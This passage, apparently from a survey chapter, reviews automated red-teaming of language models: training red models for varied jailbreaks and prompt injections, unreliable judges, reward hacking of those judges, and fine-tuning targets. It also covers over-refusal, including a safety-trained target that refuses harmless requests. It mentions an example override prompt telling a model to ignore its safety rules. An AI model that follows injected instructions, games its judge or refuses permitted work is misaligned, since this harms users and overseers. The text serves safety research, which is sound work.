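Another way to get varied attacks is to decide in advance what each one should achieve. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) takes this approach. The researchers first used a language model to produce thousands of goals, by inventing them from a few examples or rewriting prompts from an existing dataset. They then trained a red model to write an attack for whatever goal it received. The goals didn't have to come with working attacks, so simple prompting was enough to produce them.

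Each goal has its own test of success. If the goal is to make the target urge the user to exercise, the score is the probability that another language model answers "yes" when asked whether the reply urges exercise. Separate tests are especially useful for prompt injection, where no general judge can decide what counts as a failure. For example, a reply in French may be what the user asked for or the result of an injected instruction.

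The red model makes several attempts at each goal and sees its earlier attempts and how they did. The reward for an attempt is a product:

success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt. It keeps the attack close to an example written for that goal, and since the examples are varied, this discourages the red model from using the same attack for every goal. The difference term applies from the second attempt onwards and equals 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. The brevity term is meant to stop the red model from making an attack look new by padding it with irrelevant text. Because the terms are multiplied, a very low value for success, similarity or difference lowers the whole reward, and the red model can't make up for it with the other terms.

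Even when given different goals, the red model tended to reuse the same tactic, such as asking for a satirical opinion column. Beutel and colleagues therefore designed a version of the difference term to compare only style. They embed the example attacks for all the goals in a batch, then remove the part of each new attack's embedding that those example embeddings can account for. What remains should mostly reflect how the red model made the request rather than what it asked for.

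The experiments tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, using red models about the size of GPT-3.5. These red models had no safety training, since it might have made them refuse to attack. The results below are for attacks meant to draw unsafe replies, averaged over ten attempts per goal. Both diversity scores are based on cosine similarity, and a higher score means the attacks are more varied.

| Red model | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
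|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning on a general judge's score | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, trained on several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, trained on several attempts, with the style term | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The goal-based methods were somewhat less successful but produced much more diverse attacks. However, these success rates count any reply that OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged, whether or not it met the goal. By the goals' own tests, the success rate was 15% for the red model trained on single attempts and only 3% for those trained on several. The success term in the reward was the average of the general classifier's score and the goal's own test, so the red model could get half of it without meeting the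 goal, and usually did. Multiplying the two scores might have prevented this, but would have made rewards rarer early in training.

Prompt injection gives a cleaner comparison because success was measured only by each goal's own check. The researchers trained the red model on instructions hidden in web pages, then tested it on new goals with instructions hidden in the output of software tools. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model was prompted with one example, 32% after training on single attempts, and 42% after training on several attempts. With the style term, the success rate was 35%, but style diversity rose from 0.50 to 0.62. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

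### Training for diversity first and toxicity second

*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) splits the training into two stages. In the first, which does not involve the target, the red model trains only for novelty in wording and meaning, and another model paraphrases its prompts to add variety. In the second, the reward combines novelty with toxicity, measured as the highest score among several replies to the same prompt. The KL penalty now uses the first-stage red model as its reference. The penalty starts strong to preserve the variety from the first stage, then gradually weakens so that the red model can move towards more toxic attacks.

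Lee and Lee choose the final version using the harmonic mean of diversity *D* and toxicity *T*, 2*DT*/(*D* + *T*), which is low whenever either number is low. For example, if *D* is 0.9 and *T* is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18.

With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the target, ToxiPrompt reached a harmonic mean of toxicity and diversity of 0.779. The best of the four earlier methods, a curiosity-based one called CALM, reached 0.680, and Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet reached 0.567. Most of ToxiPrompt's lead over CALM comes from higher diversity (0.970 compared with 0.768), since toxicity was closer (0.651 compared with 0.610). Human raters found a wider gap in harmfulness (0.850 compared with 0.517), but they rated a sample of each method's 30 most harmful replies, so their ratings don't describe typical attacks.

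Diversity in this comparison is 1 minus Self-BLEU, so it measures only differences in wording. Some of ToxiPrompt's highest-scoring prompts contain text in languages other than English, which reduces their overlap with English prompts even if the requests are the same.

### What diversity scores miss

Word-based diversity measures, such as Self-BLEU and Distinct-2, treat a paraphrase as a new attack. Distinct-2 is the number of distinct two-word sequences in a set of prompts divided by the total number of two-word sequences. Embedding distance is supposed to solve this problem by comparing meanings. Researchers usually calculate it as 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over every pair of prompts.

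Yun and colleagues found that a set of prompts could score fairly well on embedding distance and still be narrow. When they trained a GFlowNet red model against a small Qwen chat model, the examples they printed all asked where somebody lives. The person and the wording varied, but every prompt belonged to the same harm category, privacy. Examples from a red model with novelty rewards all concerned weaknesses in computer networks. A developer who used either set to look for problems would learn about only one of the target's weaknesses.

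Yun and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called categorical distance. A safety classifier assigns each prompt to one of 11 harm categories, or to a twelfth for harmless prompts. Two prompts have a distance of 0 if they are in the same category and 1 if they are not, and the measure is the average over all pairs. In a large set, this is close to

1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₁₂²)

where each *p* is the share of prompts in one category. A set that is entirely about privacy scores 0, however varied its wording. One that is evenly divided among six categories scores 0.83, and the highest possible score is about 0.92. On this measure, the GFlowNet and novelty-reward red models did poorly, while Yun and colleagues' own method, which retrains the target at intervals, found attacks in six of the 11 harm categories.

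Categorical distance also has limitations. Harmless prompts count as a category, so a set that is half harmless and half about privacy scores 0.5. The score also depends on how accurately the classifier labels prompts. One of the six categories in Yun and colleagues' example was specialised advice, but the prompt they give for it asks about the standard treatment for tetanus, which does not look like an attack. The measure does not account for tactics either, so a red model that used the same trick in every category would score well, even though a developer might be able to fix all of those failures at once. Beutel and colleagues' style measure would detect the repeated trick, but by design, it does not count differences in what the attacks ask for.

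Reading the prompts helps to catch problems that diversity measures can miss. Beutel and colleagues found that the attacks from novelty rewards seemed diverse by their measures but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

Lee and colleagues also compared the methods without using a similarity score. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it to refuse each method's attacks, then tested every copy against every method's attacks. The copy trained on attacks from the two-stage GFlowNet was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods, while none of the other copies could withstand the GFlowNet's attacks. This suggests that the GFlowNet's attacks covered weaknesses that the other methods had missed.

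## How the judge scores attacks and how it can be fooled

All these ways of training the red model rely on the judge's score, which often also determines what the target is trained on. If the judge is wrong, both models can learn the wrong thing while the loop's metrics keep improving.

### Four kinds of judge

A reward model, such as either of the two in MART, takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number with no explanation, so a developer who doubts the number has to read the reply.

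A safety classifier sorts replies into named classes. One widely used example comes from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing models. The classifier reads a harmful request and a reply, then outputs "Yes" if the reply carries out the request and "No" if it doesn't. Its score is *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No)), where *p*(Yes) and *p*(No) are the probabilities it gives to each answer as the next token.

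A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge by following a written rubric. *ARES* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) gave one a list of prohibited uses along with each prompt and reply. The model returned an explanation and a score from 0, for a firm refusal, to 5, for criminal instructions so detailed that a child could follow them. Developers can change a rubric without any training, but small choices in it can change the verdict. For example, *ARES* counts only a score of 0 as safe, so a vague reply that gives no practical help can count as unsafe.

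A programmatic check scores an attack with ordinary code. Wallace and colleagues used such checks when training GPT-Red, for example to test whether the target had revealed a secret PIN. Code applies the same rule every time, but it needs an exact definition of failure, which nobody has for bad medical advice.

Judges also differ in which version of the request they receive. The HarmBench classifier receives the underlying harmful request, while MART's reward model receives the prompt as the red model wrote it. If that prompt disguises its purpose, MART's judge has to work out that purpose before it can recognise a harmful answer.

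### False alarms and misses

A judge can mark a harmless reply as harmful (a false alarm) or a harmful reply as safe (a miss). False alarms lower precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. Misses lower recall, which is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 replies. The last column of the table is the attack success rate each judge would report for these replies, calculated from its precision and recall.

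| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a rubric | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a rubric | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The comparison favours the classifier, because the replies came from the set its developers used to validate it. The other three judges are small general models, and Gao did not tune their rubric, so larger models with better instructions might do much better. Still, the measured success rate for the same replies could be 3% or 53%, depending on the judge.

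In a loop like MART, a false alarm by the judge adds a harmless prompt to the red model's training data and the seed database. The red model then writes variations on it, which may also score well if the judge makes the same mistake on similar replies. If the target trains by reinforcement learning on the same score, it loses reward for a harmless answer, which could push it towards over-refusal.

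When the judge misses an unsafe reply, the successful attack is left out of the red model's training data, so the loop is less likely to explore that weakness further. The unsafe reply may also become an example for the target to learn from. MART requires such examples to score high on both helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness requirement offers little protection because a full answer to a dangerous question can easily look helpful.

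As the target gets safer, false alarms make up a larger share of the recorded successes. In Gao's sample, the HarmBench classifier flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless replies, or 16%. If it judged 1,000 replies with the same error rates and only 50 were harmful, it would flag about 49 harmful replies and 152 harmless ones. Three quarters of the red model's new training examples would be false alarms, and the reported success rate would be 20% instead of the true 5%. The real figures would probably be better, since a safer target gives more plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

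### Attacks that exploit the judge

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. An attack can do this without anyone intending it. For example, Best-of-N tries many small variations of a prompt and keeps the reply that the judge rates as most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, then 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. A red model trained on the judge's score can produce false successes more often, because it can learn which replies set off false alarms.

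Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models. The prompts ranged from plain harmful requests to automated attacks, and an automatic judge had already flagged every reply as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The text gives the two percentages the other way round, but it also describes harmless ratings as the most common.)

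The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. They would do better on ordinary replies, because the first judge had already filtered out most of the plain refusals from this subset. But a red model learns from the replies that a judge flags, so accuracy on these harder cases matters a lot for its training.

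Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's sample, this gives 53% × 0.835, or about 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the estimate from 8.4% to 7.9%, which is further from the truth, because that judge's main error is missing successful attacks. Dividing by recall as well would correct for both false positives and missed attacks. However, precision and recall vary with the attack and the target, so developers need human labels for replies like the ones they are scoring.

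### MART's judge and its human raters

The same reward model selected MART's training data and scored its results, so the target might have learned to satisfy this judge without becoming safer. Ge and colleagues recognised this risk and also had people rate the replies. For comparison, they included three chat models that had gone through much more safety work.

| Share of replies judged unsafe | SafeEval, people | SafeEval, judge | Anthropic Harmless, people | Anthropic Harmless, judge |
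|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 17.2% | 31.4% | 12.1% | 26.7% |
| MART, final round | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| ChatGPT | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

On SafeEval, the violation rate fell by 85% according to the judge but by only 54% according to people. The judge was stricter than people when scoring the original model and more lenient when scoring the final one. This could mean the loop overfitted to its judge and taught the target to write unsafe replies that this particular reward model misses.

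The results for the other models make this less likely. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not trained against MART's judge, but the judge was almost as lenient on them. The judge's scores differ from people's by 3.2 percentage points for MART, 2.8 for ChatGPT and 2.9 for GPT-4. On a test of 752 prompts, the difference between MART and ChatGPT is about three replies. Llama 2-Chat is a less useful comparison because its own training used reward models from the same project. On Anthropic Harmless, the judge was still stricter than people on MART's final model, at 6.9% compared with 4.9%.

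More likely, the judge's errors depend on the model it is scoring. It seems too strict on a model with little safety training and too lenient on a carefully trained one. The violation rate on SafeEval rises by 11.6 points from GPT-4 to Vanilla when humans score the replies, but by 28.7 points when the judge does. If the judge had the same false-alarm and miss rates for every model, its violation rate could not rise by more than the human-scored rate. Its scores may depend partly on style, such as whether a reply mentions the danger, but Ge and colleagues did not test this.

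MART's target therefore probably became safer, though by less than the judge's scores suggest. The judge and the human raters also ranked the five models in the same order on both test sets. But people rated only the first and last versions of the target, so their ratings can't confirm the small gains the judge recorded in the last round. They also can't rule out slight overfitting.

### How GPT-Red rejects false successes

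GPT-Red trains its red model with reinforcement learning at a very large scale, which gives the model many chances to find flaws in the scoring. Wallace and colleagues therefore check the attack as well as the target's response.

In a realistic prompt injection, an attacker might control the text of one web page but not the search tool that retrieves it. A red model that could rewrite anything the target reads would succeed easily without revealing a realistic weakness. GPT-Red can therefore insert attacks only in a designated place, such as one email or file. Language models and code check that each attack follows the rules, which can include limits on its length and format. An invalid attack gets a reward of zero, whatever the target does.

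For attacks that try to elicit disallowed content, the judge uses a rubric to score how close the target's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. Two filters block easy ways to raise this score. The first rejects prompts that already contain the disallowed content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Without it, the red model could write the dangerous material itself and earn a reward when the target repeated it, although a real attacker would gain nothing new. The second rejects conversations unlike anything a user would plausibly write.

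These filters can also reject a valid attack. The red model then gets no reward for it and learns to avoid what may be a real weakness. Wallace and colleagues inspected their validity checks and judged them highly effective, but did not report error rates.

Red models can exploit even exact rules. In one example, the target's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the red model asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking code would count a Chinese reply as a violation, although the instructions probably weren't meant to ban Chinese. Wallace and colleagues say their red models commonly exploit such edge cases, and they use a collection of them to test the target's robustness. A target could improve on this test partly by learning how the code applies ambiguous rules.

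Human checks can correct some of these errors. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 on a set of prompt injections written by people, the grader recorded one successful attack. A person reviewed it and found the grader was wrong, so the researchers reported 100% robustness. As Perez and colleagues had pointed out, this kind of check catches false alarms but not successful attacks that the grader missed.

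### Repairing the reward model before the target

ARES searches for harmful replies that the reward model scores highly and uses them to retrain it, because checking attacks doesn't correct the reward model's errors. A language model called the Safety Mentor writes each attack by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic from fixed lists. It also writes one harmful reply and one safe reply to each attack.

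The target answers the attack, and a rubric-based judge scores its answer. Separately, the reward model scores the two prepared replies and should score the safe one higher. The results show which model needs repair.

| Where the failure is | What happens | What ARES retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The target's answer is safe, but the reward model gives the prepared harmful reply a high score | Reward model |
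| Target | The target's answer is harmful, and the reward model gives it a low score | Target |
| Both | The target's answer is harmful, and the reward model gives it a high score | Reward model, then target |

When an attack succeeds, ARES becomes more likely to reuse its components. It multiplies their weights by

1 + 0.2 × (judge's score / 5) + 0.2 × (reward model's score / 40, up to a maximum of 1)

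An attack that reaches the maximum on both scores raises the weights by 40%, before a cap and rescaling. The search therefore favours attacks whose harmful replies receive a high reward.

Liang and colleagues first retrain the reward model, teaching it to prefer the safe reply in the cases it got wrong. They then train the target by reinforcement learning, using the repaired reward model's scores. If the target were trained first, it would keep earning rewards for some of the behaviour the repair is meant to remove. Both stages include data on general helpfulness and on harmless requests that look dangerous, to limit over-refusal.

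In the main experiment, the target was Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, and the repair used 4,000 examples. The reward model's accuracy on a set of adversarial questions rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. Its accuracy on harmless requests fell from 95.2% to 93.4%, so the repair added a few false alarms. The target's share of safe replies on HarmBench rose from 75% to 95%, but it also wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7%.

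When Liang and colleagues repaired only the target, using 3,000 attacks, it reached 86% on HarmBench. The full method, which also repairs the reward model, normally uses more attacks, but it reached 91% with only 2,000 examples. The amount of data therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, which is fairly good evidence that repairing the reward model helps.

When the researchers repeated the search on the repaired system, the share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Both searches used the same kinds of attack, so the drop doesn't show how the system would handle different ones.

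ARES still depends on its rubric-based judge. Liang and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, because ARES uses the judge only to find failures and trains the target on the repaired reward model's scores. But the same judge calculates the final safety rates. If it misses a kind of harm, both the search and the final test are less likely to reveal that harm.

Three security researchers checked the judge's labels on 100 replies from the search. They agreed with all of its "safe" labels and, on average, 96% of its "unsafe" labels. Labels from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched 98% of the "safe" labels and 97% of the "unsafe" ones. However, these replies came from the target before its repair, and the MART results suggest that a judge's errors can change as the target becomes safer.

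### Training the judge as a third player

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge throughout the loop. Each cycle updates the red model, then the target, then the judge, which the paper calls the evaluator. All three start from the same Qwen3 model.

The evaluator scores each of the target's replies −1 if it is unsafe, 0 if it is a bare refusal, and 1 if it is safe and gives useful guidance. This scoring favors safe, useful replies over bare refusals, much like MART's helpfulness threshold, which excludes bare refusals from the training data.

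The evaluator trains on prompts and replies from the red model's attacks on the targets. Several other safety models vote on whether each reply is safe, and further models then judge its usefulness to give the final label. The evaluator learns to match these labels through reinforcement learning.

Tan and colleagues tested the evaluator on 3,000 labelled replies. Its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% with 4 billion weights, from 54.9% to 64.3% with 8 billion, and from 97.0% to 98.2% with 14 billion. They built the test by having a model write each type of reply and keeping only those on which a second labelling system agreed. This probably removed many borderline cases, but the two smaller evaluators were still wrong more than a third of the time.

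The targets became safer at all three sizes. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate on the public JailBreakBench test fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. The smaller targets' improvement is surprising, given how inaccurate their evaluators were. Those evaluators may have mostly confused refusals with useful guidance, which would affect the target's helpfulness more than its safety. The overall accuracy figures can't show whether this happened.

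It is also unclear how much the evaluator's training contributed. When Tan and colleagues trained the red model without training the target or the evaluator, its attacks became much less varied. To measure the benefit of training the evaluator, they would need to keep only the evaluator fixed.

### Where the correct labels come from

If a judge trained only on its own verdicts, nothing would correct its mistakes. The red model would learn to avoid successful attacks that the judge marks as failures, and the target could keep producing harmful replies to them. Both repairs therefore use labels from outside the judge being trained.

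Some labels in ARES come from how the examples are made. The Safety Mentor is instructed to write one harmful reply and one safe reply, so the researchers know which one the reward model should prefer. These labels are correct only if the Safety Mentor follows its instructions, and they cover only the topics on its list. ARES relies on the rubric-based judge to identify failures in the target's own answers.

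TriPlay-RL relies on a vote, which helps most when the voters make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues chose different kinds of model to reduce shared errors, but acknowledge that some errors will remain and that the loop may amplify them.

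Human labels can check all of these sources if people also read replies the judge marked as safe. This takes a lot of reading when misses are rare. If 2% of those replies are harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain two harmful replies on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. A sample of 500 would contain about ten. Developers would also need new samples as training continues, because labels from an early target may not reveal the judge's errors on a later one.

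## How the target is fine-tuned

After the judge scores a round's replies, the loop has a list of attacks that worked on the target. These attacks only show what the target got wrong, so training also needs information about what it should have done. The three common ways to supply this are to give the target safe replies to imitate, to show it a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, and to let it respond freely and reward good replies.

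### Imitating safe replies

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on attack prompts paired with safe replies. It is the simplest method, but every reply in the data has to be good. The data contains no unsafe replies, so the target is not directly trained to avoid them.

MART fine-tunes the target on its own replies that passed both thresholds, which leaves out most of the successful attacks. In Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues avoid this gap by adding a refusal instruction to each successful attack, recording the target's reply, and training the target to give the same reply without the instruction. This produces a safe reply for every attack and adds only 1 hour 18 minutes to the 22.5 hours needed to train the red model, but it teaches the target only to refuse.

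### Learning from pairs of replies

Preference training needs two replies to the same prompt and a label for which is better. A widely used method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write *g*(*r*) for the natural logarithm of the target's new probability of giving reply *r*, divided by its probability before the update. This is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The DPO loss for one pair is

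−log *σ*(*β* × [*g*(safe) − *g*(unsafe)])

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before the update, both *g* terms are zero, *σ* is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the safe reply and halves that of the unsafe one. The bracket becomes 1.39 and, with *β* = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. As the gap between the replies widens, the pair has less effect on training. When *β* times the bracket reaches 3, the pair pushes the weights about a tenth as hard as it did at the start.

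The formula comes from the same solution as the ideal red model's. In that solution, a reply's reward equals *β* × *g*(*r*) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when we subtract one reply's reward from the other's, so DPO can train on the pairs without a separate reward model.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two *g* terms. If the safe reply became half as likely and the unsafe one an eighth as likely, the bracket would still be 1.39. DPO therefore teaches the target to favour the safe reply over the unsafe one, but doesn't guarantee that the safe reply becomes more likely. The lost probability could go to a third reply that nobody has checked.

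### SEAS, a loop built on pairs

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train both the red model and the target. Both start as Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights and no safety training. In the initialisation stage that begins the loop, the red model learns from about 16,000 stored attacks to write an attack of the same type as the examples in its prompt. The target learns to follow instructions from about 101,000 ordinary examples.

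In the attack stage, the researchers build 5,000 seed prompts, each containing three stored attacks of one type. The red model writes five new attacks from each seed, and the target gives five replies to each attack. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labels all 125,000 replies.

In the third stage, the researchers pair the results and update both models. For the target, each pair is a safe reply and an unsafe reply to the same attack. For the red model, each pair is a successful attack and a failed one written from the same seed. The researchers then return to the attack stage with the updated models and repeat this cycle three times.

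Sampling five replies to each attack lets the target train on attacks that succeed, as long as at least one reply is safe. If half of the target's replies to an attack are unsafe and the replies are independent, a sample of five has a 94% chance of including both safe and unsafe replies. If 5% or 95% are unsafe, the chance is 23%. The method therefore gets most of its data from attacks that the target handles inconsistently, and none from attacks that always work. Diao and colleagues needed only 2,000 pairs per round for the target, so they had plenty to choose from.

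The table shows how the target did on three fixed sets of prompts. SEAS-Test comes from the same collection as the seeds.

| Share of replies judged unsafe | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAS-Test | 62.20% | 21.35% | 10.95% | 7.00% | 15.52% |
| BeaverTails | 24.86% | 7.14% | 6.14% | 5.14% | 1.71% |
| Anthropic red-team prompts | 20.36% | 3.80% | 3.20% | 2.50% | 0.45% |

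As in MART, the first round brought most of the improvement. The final target beat GPT-4 on Diao and colleagues' own test, but on the other two tests its rate of unsafe replies was three to six times GPT-4's. Diao and colleagues nevertheless describe it as about as safe as GPT-4.

The final target also did worse on plain harmful requests than on disguised ones, which use tricks such as role-play. In SEAS-Test, 17.0% of the plain requests still succeeded after three rounds, compared with 5.7% of the disguised ones. At the start, the disguised requests had succeeded more often. Only about 350 of the collection's 18,000 prompts are plain requests, so the target was probably trained on fewer of them.

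Diao and colleagues also tested every version of the red model against every version of the target.

| Attack success rate | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original red model | 54.89% | 16.44% | 6.33% | 3.12% |
| Red model after round 1 | 88.21% | 59.02% | 14.55% | 7.08% |
| Red model after round 2 | 91.28% | 90.55% | 51.47% | 24.92% |
| Red model after round 3 | 95.17% | 97.06% | 92.93% | 73.97% |

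Each target resists older red models much better than the red model from its own round. The final target gave unsafe replies to 7% of SEAS-Test, but the final red model's attacks on it succeeded 74% of the time. Some of those successes may be false positives, because Llama Guard 2 scored the attacks and had also supplied the labels that the red model trained on for three rounds.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the final red model succeeded against the final target only 1.1% of the time. They call the results of the two experiments consistent. Both targets improved on the fixed tests, but the red model kept up with its target only in the first experiment.

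To compare DPO with imitation, Diao and colleagues trained the target on the same data by supervised fine-tuning. After one round, the rate of unsafe replies on SEAS-Test was 67.9%, slightly worse than at the start, and after two it was 32.9%. DPO had reached 21.4% and 11.0%. This suggests that the unsafe replies contain useful information, although the gap may be smaller with better settings for imitation. MART halved its target's violations in one round by imitation, with the help of context distillation and a filter for helpfulness. (*SEAS* also lists a MART baseline, but its scores are identical to those of the imitation run, so it doesn't seem to be a separate test.)

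### Crediting early turns in a conversation

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks alarming on its own. The target might give harmless background in its second reply, add detail in its third, and provide something dangerous in its fourth. Training only on the fourth reply teaches the target to stop once the conversation has gone wrong, but not to change the earlier replies that led there.

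Guo and colleagues designed MTSA to train the earlier replies too. At a given turn, they take two possible replies, A and B, and continue the conversation from each until it ends, after at most five turns. A reward model that weighs both safety and helpfulness scores the two finished conversations. Using *g* as before, the loss is

([*g*(A) − *g*(B)]/*η* − [*R*(A) − *R*(B)])²

where *R* is the reward for the finished conversation and *η* is a constant that controls how far the target can move in one update. Suppose the conversation that follows A scores 0.9, the one that follows B scores 0.3, and *η* is 1. The loss is zero when training has made A e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as likely relative to B as it was before. An early reply gets credit or blame for how the conversation ends, even if the reply itself looks harmless. The size of the change also depends on the difference in reward, whereas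 DPO only uses which reply is better.

Playing out the conversations takes extra computing, and by the paper's token counts, MTSA uses about 20% more tokens than training on the last turn alone. The estimate of each reply's value is also noisy, because how the conversation ends depends partly on what the red model writes next. Guo and colleagues chose to play out the conversations because models trained to predict the final reward often do badly on long ones.

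The loop ran for three rounds, each with 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. The first round used a safety instruction to rewrite harmful replies, much as in MART. The final red model's attack success rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5% against Zephyr and from 50.5% to 24.0% against Llama 2. Zephyr also became more resistant to two multi-turn attacks from other research groups, with the success rate falling from 43.5% to 12.5% for ActorAttack and from 57.5% to 19.5% for RedQueen. These two results are better evidence of a general improvement because the loop didn't train on those attacks.

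An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o, the judge, gave the reply the maximum harm score of 5. In one conversation that counted as a successful defence, the target says it can't condone data theft and then starts to list the steps a criminal would take. GPT-4o gave the target's replies in that conversation scores of 1 to 3.

MTSA also outperformed supervised fine-tuning and DPO on safety and helpfulness in multi-turn conversations. This supports using future rewards, though it doesn't show how much of the gain came from crediting early turns and how much from using the size of the reward.

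### Rewarding resistance and the user's task

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score whatever the target does, but it doesn't need good replies or matched pairs as training data. It suits software agents, which may take many steps before an attack succeeds or fails.

Suppose a user asks the target agent to summarise some emails, and one of them contains a planted instruction to forward private files. The agent could obey the instruction, refuse to read the emails, or write the summary and ignore the instruction. If the reward depended only on resisting the attack, refusing would score the same as writing the summary and ignoring the instruction, so the agent could learn to refuse the whole task. Adding a reward for finishing the summary makes the third response score highest.

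When OpenAI trains GPT-Red, the defender models earn a reward of this kind for resisting attacks and completing their original tasks, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*. OpenAI has also used GPT-Red's attacks in training every production model since GPT-5.3. In TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues apply a similar idea to chat by rewarding a bare refusal less than a safe reply with useful guidance.

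The method can require a lot of computing power. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's training used computing on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. The method also depends on how well the checks define success. For instance, if an agent can pass the task check with an empty summary, training may teach it to write empty summaries.

### Over-refusal

A target that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Training only on refusals pushes the target towards this, because a refusal is the right answer to every training example. The training data therefore also needs requests that the target should answer, especially harmless ones that resemble attacks.

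Over-refusal can affect far more people than attacks do. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. Training that reduces the attack success rate from 10% to 5% prevents five unsafe replies. If the same training raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by one percentage point, it adds 999 refusals. An unsafe reply may do much more harm than a refusal, but a developer needs both numbers to judge whether the change is worthwhile.

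Active Attacks has the highest risk of over-refusal among these loops because its targets trained only on refusals, and some of the prompts that Yun and colleagues list as attacks are harmless. One asks about Spanish laws against attacking people, and another asks how to keep other users off your own network. The targets resisted almost every attack in the paper's comparisons, but a target trained to refuse harmless prompts like these would score well while becoming less useful.

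Yun and colleagues checked for side effects on one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with six general benchmarks covering areas such as factual knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. Five scores rose slightly and one fell by about half a percentage point. However, a target could keep these scores and still refuse any question that mentions a weapon or a drug. Neither the main paper nor its appendix reports a test of whether the targets refuse harmless requests.

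XSTest is a public benchmark designed for this purpose. It has 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. Diao and colleagues used XSTest and also wrote 300 harmless prompts in the style of attacks. One contains an instruction to ignore the safety rules, followed by a question about how to promote healthy living. Wrong refusals stayed about level on XSTest and fell from round to round on their own prompts, so the target hadn't learned to refuse everything that looked like an attack.

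The table summarises what each group measured.

| Loop | General ability or helpfulness | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| MART | 3–4% lower in round 4 than in round 1 on its own test; almost unchanged on AlpacaEval | No separate test |
| SEAS | MT-Bench rose from 7.09 to 7.45; Arena-Hard rose from 4.6 to 13.3 | Stable on XSTest; fell on its own prompts |
| MTSA, Zephyr | MT-Bench rose from 6.76 to 6.78; AlpacaEval fell from 78.4 to 77.5 | Conflicting results |
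| Active Attacks | Six benchmarks changed by between −0.6 and +3.2 points | No test |
| Training on GPT-Red's attacks | No loss, according to OpenAI | No increase, according to OpenAI |

MART's small loss of helpfulness probably understates the total, because Ge and colleagues measured it from the end of round 1 and so left out any loss during that round, when safety improved most. Their test used 480 ordinary questions on subjects such as education and relationships, so it would also miss refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Still, they kept the loss small without adding any helpfulness data, whereas the Llama 2 team had used about ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data. When Guo and colleagues ran MART on Llama 2-7B-Chat, its AlpacaEval score fell from 71.4 to 66.2, so the size of the loss may depend on the model.

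SEAS mixed its 2,000 safety pairs per round with 7,000 general pairs in the first round and 14,000 in each of the next two. Training on the general pairs alone raised the Arena-Hard score to 13.4, almost the same as the final target's, but made the target slightly less safe. The final target's higher score therefore seems to come from the general data, so it isn't evidence that safety training makes a model more capable.

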